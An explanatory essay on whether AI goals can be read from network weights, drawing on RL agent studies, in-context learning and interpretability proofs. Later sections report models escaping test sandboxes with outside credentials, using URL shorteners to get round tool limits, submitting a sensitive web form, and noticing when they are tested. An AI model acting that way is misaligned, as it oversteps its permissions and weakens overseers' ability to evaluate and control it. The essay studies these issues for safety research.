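What a network's output is connected to also matters. Chalmers uses a thermostat as an example of a very simple system with a goal, such as a temperature of 70 degrees. Suppose it sends a signal whenever the temperature is below 70. If the signal turns on a heater, the room warms up to 70. If the same thermostat is connected to an air conditioner instead, a room below 70 keeps getting colder.

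Some goals may not be in the weights. Chalmers distinguishes lasting attitudes, which a network would encode in its weights, from attitudes active at a particular moment, which it would encode in its activations. If a user asks a language model to win a game of chess, the weights determine how it responds, but the goal of winning that game comes from the prompt.

### Labels from the vocabulary

Unlike the six-token network, a language model has labels for its inputs and outputs. They come from its tokenizer, which matches each token to a piece of text. Without a tokenizer, the rows and columns of the tables that Elhage and colleagues read would have been labeled only with numbers. The tokenizer is separate from the weights, but people can read it without running the model.

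Fresco and colleagues describe a locust neuron that shows how surrounding parts can determine what a system computes. The neuron helps the insect escape from approaching objects. At one point in the neuron, a signal for the object's apparent size and a signal for its speed add together. Earlier parts of the neuron compress these signals roughly logarithmically, and a later part approximately reverses the compression. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so in this neuron the addition serves to multiply size by speed.

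They also point out that the surrounding parts may need interpretation too. A tokenizer connects a token to the text "water", but the connection between that text and the liquid depends on how people use the word. Chalmers suggests that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the natural language they use. If so, the tokenizer and human speakers together determine what a model's inputs and outputs mean.

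Someone who knew English might recover a lost tokenizer by treating the vocabulary as a cipher. They could look for token names that make the model's predictions resemble ordinary sentences. With 50,000 tokens, probably very few sets of names would fit well. But this relies on knowing what the model was trained on. Claude Opus 5.5 relied on similar knowledge when it misnamed the reordered outputs of an image classifier.

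The parts of a network between its inputs and outputs are harder to label. A vector that raises the logit of "money" could represent money, the word "money" or financial topics in general. Chalmers considers it a tricky question whether language models' attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world.

### Calculating what a unit responds to

If we know what the inputs are, we can sometimes calculate what an internal state correlates with instead of testing it. The third unit in the ReLU network is active only when x is above 99.9. Suppose x is documented as a patient's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and a hospital finds that 100 of 1,000 patients had temperatures above 99.9 and that 80 of those 100 had an infection. We can conclude that, among patients like these, the unit's activity indicates an infection with 80% probability. This calculation requires data about patients,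 but it doesn't require running the network.

The calculation is possible because the unit's condition is simple. No formula defines which images show a cat, so researchers test whether a unit responds to cats by running the network on photos of cats and other things.

Correlation also can't distinguish between things that always occur together. Suppose the shopping assistant gets its first number from the savings displayed on a website. As long as the display is accurate, the number correlates equally well with the displayed savings and the money actually saved. The difference between the two matters if the assistant can choose a shop that exaggerates its discounts.

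### Training history

A teleological theory could distinguish saving money from producing a high reading on the display if training rewarded them differently. If training rewarded the assistant for real savings, and some of the displays were wrong, then its function would be to save money. But if the program that assigned the rewards also relied on the display, training would have rewarded a high reading whether or not anyone saved money.

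This history isn't in the finished weights. If someone typed the same weights into another computer by hand, then on a theory like Shea's the copy would have no function from training, and so no content from that source. Philosophers discuss similar cases as "swamp creatures", exact copies of living things that lack the originals' history.

The original and the copy would make the same choices in the same surroundings. So if we knew a system's weights and surroundings completely, knowing its history wouldn't help us predict which outcomes it will bring about. On a teleological theory, its history does help determine which of those outcomes are mistakes. Training records are also useful in practice, since they may show which number was in dollars.

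### Why needing labels is different from needing tests

Chalmers considers the objection that meaning depends on the surroundings, which he says is the view of the most popular theories of content. In Putnam's example, the liquid that people on another planet call "water" isn't H₂O, so their word refers to something different from ours. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could include facts about the surroundings, or limit themselves to "narrow" content, which depends only on a system's internal states. They could also use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

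For the shopping assistant, a narrow description is that it prefers options with a high first number and a low second number. The weights fully support this. Turning it into a claim about money requires more information, but not necessarily runs of the network:

| Claim | Source of support | Requires running the network? |
|---|---|---|
| The network gives the highest score to the option with the largest 3 × first number − second number | Weights | No |
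| The first number is the savings displayed in dollars | The program that supplies the inputs | No |
| The assistant buys the option with the highest score | The program that acts on the output | No |
| The displayed savings are real | Checking the shops' prices | No |

Running the network wouldn't establish the last three claims either. A tester who didn't know what the numbers meant would see only that the network selected option B over option A. Behavioral tests seem to reveal meaning because testers usually choose inputs they already understand. Interpreting either weights or behavior therefore requires information from outside the network.

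Nobody can yet derive a simple formula like the shopping assistant's score for a large language model, so researchers use probes and interventions to look for internal states that track an outcome. Chalmers points out that probes work for belief-like states only when researchers know the right answers, such as where the pieces are on an Othello board. To train a probe for goals the same way, they would need independent information about the system's goals.

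## What studies of small goal-directed networks took from the weights

Researchers have some independent information about the goals of small networks that play games, because they chose the rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program lets a network act, rewards some results, and adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to them more likely. The trained network, called an agent, may still have a goal that differs from the reward, because it can learn to pursue something that coincided with the reward in training.

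### Coins, cheese and corners

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels, in which the player runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. *Understanding RL Vision* analyzes an agent that learned the game from images, with the coin as its only reward. The agent's network has two outputs: a probability for each possible action, and a value, which is roughly the agent's estimated chance of getting the coin.

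The researchers ran the network on a few thousand game images, looked for patterns in its activations, and labeled each pattern by the images that produced it most strongly. They then calculated which patterns raised or lowered the value. At one point the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin, and the value rose from 95% to 98%.

To check their labels, they edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to one kind of object, and tested each version on 10,000 levels:

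| Version | Levels lost to saws | Levels lost to left-moving enemies | Levels lost to right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to miss saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The result is good evidence for the labels, although the edit did not remove all of the network's information about saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The researchers changed weights in the experiment, but they used activations to decide what to change and failure rates to check whether the change had worked.

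In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, in a slightly different version of the game, the agent seemed to be trying to reach the end of the level instead. So what raises an agent's estimate of success can differ from what its actions aim at, and someone who saw only how coins affect that estimate might miss the difference and conclude that the agent's goal is to get the coin.

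In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a similar agent, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent has more than one goal and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

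They then looked inside the network, which has 3.5 million weights. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small sets of weights, called kernels, at every position in a grid. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, called channels. The researchers found 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a chosen part of the maze. Putting real cheese there worked better, so the network must also have other ways of tracking it.

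These experiments are strong evidence that the channels both track the cheese and affect the agent's choices, which are the two conditions for a goal. But none of this evidence came from reading weights. Mini and colleagues also identified an internal mechanism for only one of the two goals, the cheese. Nobody intended the other goal, the corner, and the evidence for it is that the agent goes there.

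### Planning in chess and Sokoban

If an agent makes plans, the outcomes they lead to are evidence of its goals. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network (2024)* looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, by swapping activations between positions and ablating attention heads. In difficult positions with one best line of play, changing the activations for squares that pieces would move to later in that line had unusually large effects on Leela's choice of move. The study did not explain how the network calculates these future moves.

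Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, but that its look-ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that habits learned in training can override look-ahead in Leela. If so, even a complete account of how Leela looks ahead wouldn't be enough to predict its moves.

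Researchers have read much more from the weights of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan in the network's activations that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used probes to find such plans, and suggested that the network searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

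Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels hold the plan, so they didn't need probes. For example, a "push right" channel is active at each square from which the agent will later push a box to the right. They labeled the channels by watching their activations, and classified 59 of the 96 as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced the share solved by 41.3%.

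With the channels labeled, the researchers could read the kernels that connect them. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 5. In simplified form, the weights build a plan like this:

1. Kernels that process the image activate "push right" at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, from which a push would put the box on the target.
2. One kernel extends this activity a square to the right, and another extends it a square to the left.
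3. Squares 1 to 4 are now all active, which is a complete plan.

Walls produce negative activations, and the same kernels spread these back along a blocked path until another path replaces it. Kernels between different directions are mostly negative, so the strongest direction at a square suppresses the others. The researchers multiplied several layers of weights into one to read the first step, much as Elhage and colleagues did for attention heads.

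The reading is approximate because the clearest kernel patterns are averages, and many individual kernels are shifted or cover an extra square or two. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. But their account led to a successful intervention. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on larger ones its plans faded before they were complete. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve one type of puzzle on boards up to 25 × 25 instead of 15 × 15.

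The researchers also call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it learned in training to pursue goals by reasoning internally, and say that its goal differs slightly from the reward. Training penalizes every step, but the plan channels don't record path length. The network usually picks shorter paths only because it finishes planning them sooner. To test this, the researchers gave it two unfinished paths that each needed two more squares to reach the target, and it chose the one with 13 squares over the one with 7.

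That experiment required running the network, although the idea came from understanding the kernels. Someone who read the kernels without running the network could still see that activity spreads across the grid in four directions and that these directions compete. They might then be able to label some channels using documentation of the game's colors and four actions, because weights connect the channels to both. But this would be a new analysis, since the published one started from activations.

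### An objective that matches the weights

The closest match between an objective and a set of weights comes from networks trained to predict numbers rather than play games. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers learn from examples in their input without any change to their weights. Each input contained ten example pairs of x and y, followed by a new x whose y the network had to predict. Each x was a list of ten numbers, and each y was one number. A linear rule, y = Wx, related x to y within each input, and W was different for every input.

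One way to solve such a task is gradient descent, the same basic method that people use to train networks. It starts with a guess for W and changes it to reduce the average squared error on the N examples:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose that x is a single number, the only example is x = 2 and y = 6, and the new input is 3. With W = 0 and η = 0.1, the step is ΔW = −0.1 × (0 − 6) × 2 = 1.2. The prediction is then 1.2 × 3 = 3.6. The rule y = 3x would give 9, so one step goes only part of the way.

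An attention head without softmax can do the same calculation. Each token holds an x and a y, so the example is (2, 6) and the new input is (3, 0). The researchers built a head by hand in which the key and the query are both x, the value is −y, and the output weights multiply by η/N. It works as follows:

1. The new token's query, 3, times the example's key, 2, is 6.
2. Multiplying by the example's value, −6, gives −36.
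3. Multiplying by 0.1 gives −3.6, which the head adds to the new token's second number.
4. The network reverses the sign and outputs 3.6.

This works for any examples, because both methods compute (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ times the new x.

The researchers then trained a layer of this kind from random weights and compared it with the hand-built one. The two products that determine what a head does, QK and OV, closely matched between the layers after one correction for scale. Without softmax, multiplying one product by a number and dividing the other by it doesn't change the head's output, so this correction is harmless. The network also performed the same when the researchers averaged the trained and hand-built weights.

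Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the two layers' predictions on 10,000 new tasks, and on inputs larger than any in training. These comparisons make the result more convincing, but the main claim doesn't depend on them. If the products match, the algebra above shows that the trained layer takes a gradient step on every input. If they match only approximately, we can calculate from the weights how far apart the predictions could be on inputs of a given size.

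It is less obvious that the weights determine the objective. When W starts at 0, the first step would be the same if the aim were to make the average of yᵢ × Wxᵢ as large as possible, which has nothing to do with reducing errors. The two objectives lead to different values of W only if we repeat the step:

| Steps taken | W when reducing squared error | W under the other objective |
|---|---|---|
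| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.98 | 12 |

The weights are evidence for squared error, because the head also updates the example token. It changes (2, 6) to (2, 3.6), where 3.6 is the error left after the first step. A second pass through the layer would therefore take a smaller step, as in the middle column. When the researchers applied their trained layer repeatedly, scaling down each update, its error fell as it does with gradient descent. But in normal use the one-layer network takes only one step, so the difference between the objectives never affects its output.

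### Rival methods and larger models

The evidence from weights gets weaker in deeper networks. Networks with several attention layers did better than plain gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues compared them with a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. For a five-layer network, they had to tune ten numbers to make this variant match. The predictions then agreed closely, but averaging the trained and hand-built weights usually made performance worse. The match to gradient descent was also weaker with softmax.

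Other researchers describe the method differently. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning (2023)* favors a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step separately for different directions in the input. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue for iterative Newton's method, which improves its estimate much faster. In the example above, each step of gradient descent leaves 60% of the remaining error, so 13% is left after four steps. Newton's method squares the remaining share each time, so it goes from the same 60% to 36%, then 13%, then less than 2%.

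Fu and colleagues ran the networks and compared the predictions available after each layer with successive steps of both methods. They found that each middle layer does about three steps of Newton's method. They also proved that a transformer can carry out Newton's method, and *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended such constructions to another kind of regression. But as with Gromov's formula for modular addition, a proof that some weights would work doesn't show that training finds them. The disagreement is mostly about deeper networks, so it doesn't undermine the match in a single layer.

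Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to language models by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, though the items were still lists of numbers generated by simple rules. The weights they built by hand for this task need each token to contain the previous item as well as the current one, so they predicted that the first layer of a trained network would combine the two. Probes confirmed this in networks with seven attention layers, using the networks' activations rather than their weights.

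These findings don't establish that language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models might use similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Language models use softmax and many layers, and both changes made the match worse in small networks. Prompts also rarely consist of neat pairs of numbers, so it isn't clear what error the model would be reducing.

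Even in the small networks, the objective is only to fit some examples. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this may count as optimization but point out that it isn't agentic behavior. The network reduces an error within its own calculation and outputs a prediction, without choosing actions to achieve an outcome.

### Why the label "goal" came from watching

Researchers usually recognized an agent's goal by watching where it went. They could interpret a channel as tracking cheese because they knew what cheese looked like and could move it. They also knew the reward, which gave them a first guess about the goal, but training can't distinguish goals that always lead to the same actions. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, agents learn to find an object with a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross. An agent that seeks anything red would earn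 the same reward as one that seeks crosses of any color, unless a distracting object shares one of these features. The easiest way to tell them apart is to offer a red ring and a blue cross and see which the agent approaches.

The weights determine what the agent would do in that test, but for a convolutional network with many layers, the only known practical way to calculate it is to run the network on the image. For the single attention layer, a few lines of algebra cover every input.

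Labels can also come from documentation. In the 2026 experiments by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra used only a small network's weights to name the game the network had learned to play. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* points out that the prompt had labeled the network's inputs, including one for "reward targets". A label like that reveals most of the answer, so the weights show only how the network responds to those targets.

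If we discarded all the results from running the networks, the main claim would still be supported in only one of the table's five cases, the regression network. We would still know part of the Sokoban network's planning mechanism, but we would lose most of the labels that let us recognize it as planning.

| Network | Claim | Evidence from weights | Evidence from activations | Evidence from behavior or interventions | Does the claim survive without runs? |
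|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | It detects coins and hazards and uses them to estimate success | None; researchers edited weights to test labels | Patterns labeled from game images | Failure rates after edits; where it goes when the coin moves | No |
| Maze agent | It pursues the cheese or the corner, depending on the maze | None | 11 channels that track the cheese | Choices in about 5,000 mazes; swapped and edited activations | No |
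| Leela Chess Zero | It looks ahead in some positions | None | Information about future moves | Swapped activations and ablated heads | No |
| Sokoban agent | It plans paths for boxes and values completing a path over keeping it short | Kernels that start, extend and suppress paths | Labels for the channels | Erased and overwritten channels; larger boards; the choice of a longer path | Partly: the mechanism, but not the goal |
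| One-layer regression network | It takes a gradient step that reduces squared error | QK and OV products that match a hand-built step | None needed | Predictions on new tasks; repeated use of the layer | Yes, but the objective is to fit examples, not to affect the world |

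## What stands in the way for frontier models

Researchers could match an objective to the weights of the regression network because it had one layer, its inputs came from a formula, and its task had an exact error to reduce. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, have none of these advantages. More computing power or labor could overcome some of the obstacles, but others would remain even with unlimited computing power.

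### Errors that multiply

Small unexplained effects can ruin a proof even for a one-layer network. In the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, the main table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, leaving four that look like noise. In the network they studied most closely, the product of these leftovers changes the difference between any two scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, a number scores about 7 higher than the number just below it, so the leftovers matter little.

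To find the 1.85, however, they had to multiply the matrices out, which is the slow step that a shorter proof has to avoid. The alternative is to measure each matrix separately and assume that their worst effects line up:

| Method | Limit on the leftovers' effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the four matrices | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch any input | 43 |
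| Combine the largest differences within the rows of each matrix | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

The scores for the numbers 0 to 63 span only about 440. Leftovers as large as the limit of 2,732 could reverse the network's ranking of any two numbers, so the guarantee is vacuous.

This problem is worse in deeper networks because errors can compound across layers. Suppose an account of an 80-layer network misstates the size of each layer's output by up to 5%. If all the errors go the same way, the final result can be off by a factor of 1.05⁸⁰, or about 50. If they are independent and equally likely to go either way, they typically add up to about 5% × √80, or 45%. To guarantee a total error below 5%, the account would have to be accurate to within about 0.06% at every layer. The autoencoders that Engels and colleagues studied were far less accurate than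 this, even for a single layer.

With a product of matrices, the obstacle is only the amount of computation, because we can always multiply them out. We can't do this with nonlinear layers, and the only general substitute is to run the network on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, short worst-case proofs about deep networks will often be impossible in principle.

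They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case instead. Their own network gives some idea of how well this might work. When they replaced the leftover entries with random ones of similar size, the largest effect was usually about 1.31. The true value is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so the leftover entries were not entirely noise. But the estimate of 1.31 is still much more useful than a limit of 2,732.

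Wu and colleagues propose accounting for such hidden structure by treating trained weights as the sum of a part that training selected and a random part. They leave the details to future work. Even for random networks, they don't know whether their estimates can do as well as sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

### Inputs that nobody can write down

Proving or estimating a network's average behavior requires specifying exactly how likely each input is. Wu and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as cases where people can do this. They list inputs known only through examples as a major open problem, and the text people send to a chatbot is known only in this way.

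One substitute is a second language model, which assigns an exact probability to every possible text. But a result based on it would mainly describe texts to which the second model assigns high probability, and its probabilities could differ most from those of real inputs on the rare inputs that matter for safety. Another option is to make a claim about all possible inputs, which needs no probabilities. For most interesting properties, such a claim is probably false, because it has to hold for meaningless strings and every trick a user could try.

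Tools add another difficulty, because a model that uses them partly determines its own next input. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Calculating the probability of such actions from the weights would have required a formal description of the website and the shortening services.

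With more resources, researchers could describe today's inputs more closely, but no description can be complete because it would have to include what people and websites will send the model next year. A guarantee could still be valid for the inputs described, and people would have to judge how closely real use resembles them.

### The missing definition of a goal

Even with a perfect description of the inputs, we would need a statement to prove. The theorems of Gross and colleagues all have the form

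average of f(correct answer, network's output) ≥ b

If f measures accuracy, it is 1 when the output is right and 0 when it is wrong. But f could measure any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. So to prove that a network pursues a goal G, we would have to express G formally as an f.

Suppose every outcome has a value according to G, and let f be the value of the outcome the network brings about divided by the value of the best available outcome. We could say that the network pursues G if f averages at least 0.95. This definition requires a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and it has other problems.

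The definition doesn't distinguish wanting the coin in CoinRun from wanting to reach the end of the level, unless the inputs include levels where the coin isn't at the end. It also doesn't separate goals from skill, so a weak chess program that aims to win would fall below 0.95, and a strong player who wanted only the prize money might pass.

The attempted definition also describes behavior, so two networks with different mechanisms would get the same result if they always chose the same actions. A definition in terms of weights would have to specify which internal quantities count as tracking an outcome and how much they must influence the network's choices. We could do this for the shopping assistant because a single formula ranked its options, but nobody has found such a formula for the maze agent.

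Nobody appears to have defined "pursues goal G" as a property of a large network's weights. This obstacle is conceptual, so more computing power does not help. People may still find a definition that works for some kinds of goal.

### Parts of the system outside the weights

A product's behavior also depends on more than its model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when these safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A theorem about the shared weights would hold for both products, but they could respond very differently to a request to write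 an exploit.

A model's behavior also depends on its prompt, stored memories and tools. A model that keeps notes can write something on Monday that changes what it does on Friday, so a claim about its long-term behavior has to account for the notes as well as the weights.

In principle, we can treat all of this as part of the input, or fix one configuration and analyze it as a single system. Much of it is ordinary code or text, which people can read more easily than weights. The main obstacle is therefore the amount of work, which has to be repeated because companies and users keep changing prompts and tools after a model's weights are final.

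### How far apart the sizes are

The networks that researchers have analyzed are tiny by comparison with frontier models. Developers often don't publish the size of their newest models, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* puts neural networks in general at anywhere from millions to trillions of weights. The last column of this table uses one trillion as a round figure:

| Network | Kind of account | Number of weights | Size of a trillion-weight model by comparison |
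|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to find the second-largest of three numbers | Estimate about as efficient as sampling | 32 | 31 billion times larger |
| Trained to find the largest of four numbers | Proof of at least 95.3% accuracy on average | About 8,300 | 120 million times larger |
| Random, with four hidden layers of 256 units | Estimate that beats sampling | About 330,000 | 3 million times larger |
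| Trained four-layer language model | Decomposition into parts | 67 million | 15,000 times larger |

The largest network in the table has the weakest kind of account. The decomposition doesn't guarantee anything about the language model's behavior.

Larger models take more compute to analyze, though sometimes the amount is modest. The work in the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens instead of 64, it would take about 480 million times as many operations, or roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶. That is about one 20-millionth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But the proof works only for one attention layer with no MLP, so more compute alone can't extend it to a language model.

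### What Anthropic's claims rest on now

Anthropic publishes detailed arguments about whether its models are misaligned, meaning that they have aims or habits that conflict with what their developers intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present across situations but that nobody has noticed. It gives four kinds of support:

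- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experience with training processes that were adversarial by design
- the particular processes used to train the current models
- an assessment of the current models' alignment

None of these steps is a proof or an estimate calculated from weights. Anthropic lists as one limitation of the argument that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

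Anthropic has also changed its risk assessment in response to behavior. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in earlier assessments, because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the same rating.

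The tests of Mythos 5.2 show both the value of behavioral evidence and its main weakness. Anthropic gave the model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping the sandbox. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. We can't determine from the percentages alone whether the model behaves better or has become better at noticing tests.

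Anthropic uses interpretability tools to help answer this question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card, which says that an investigator uses these tools to review the transcript of each behavioral audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

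This is more informative than asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test. But each score is for a particular transcript, so the evidence still depends on which situations Anthropic chose to run. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behavior caused by awareness of being tested. Without that estimate, we don't know how far to adjust the results of the other tests.

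### Possible ways forward

People who are optimistic about reading weights hope AI systems will do most of it. There is some evidence that AI systems can handle long formal proofs. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 formalized the long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Similar systems might be able to write proofs about networks for proof assistants to check.

However, mathematicians had already stated and proved Fermat's Last Theorem. For a frontier model's goals, we have neither a statement nor an argument to formalize. Automation therefore helps most where the obstacle is the amount of work required. Gross and colleagues add that an automated search for proofs would uncover only as much of a mechanism as the proofs needed. Several of their own proofs could be written without noticing that attention rises steadily with the size of a number, so a program searching for those proofs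 might never report this pattern.

A second hope is to train models whose weights are easier to read. The sparse models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied are progress toward this, but most of their weights still had no reliable description. Developers would also have to accept any loss in performance from such a design.

Another option is to train networks on estimates made from their weights, as Wu and colleagues did with a very small network. They think their method would not work well throughout training, because its accuracy is assured only for networks with random weights.

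The most modest proposal is to prove narrower claims, such as that a network lacks a given mechanism. This is already possible for some parts of small networks. In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, the direct path from the final number to the logits is a table with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Checking every entry establishes the most that this path can favor a wrong answer. A computer can also search the much larger table for a language model's vocabulary. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem about undetectable backdoors concerns hidden behavior in general, so it doesn't rule out proofs about one mechanism that we can describe in advance.

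Proving that a network lacks a particular mechanism doesn't prove that it lacks the goal the mechanism would serve, because a network can often do the same thing in more than one way. The maze agent, for example, must have other ways of tracking the cheese besides its 11 cheese channels, so proving that a similar agent had no such channels wouldn't prove that it ignores cheese.
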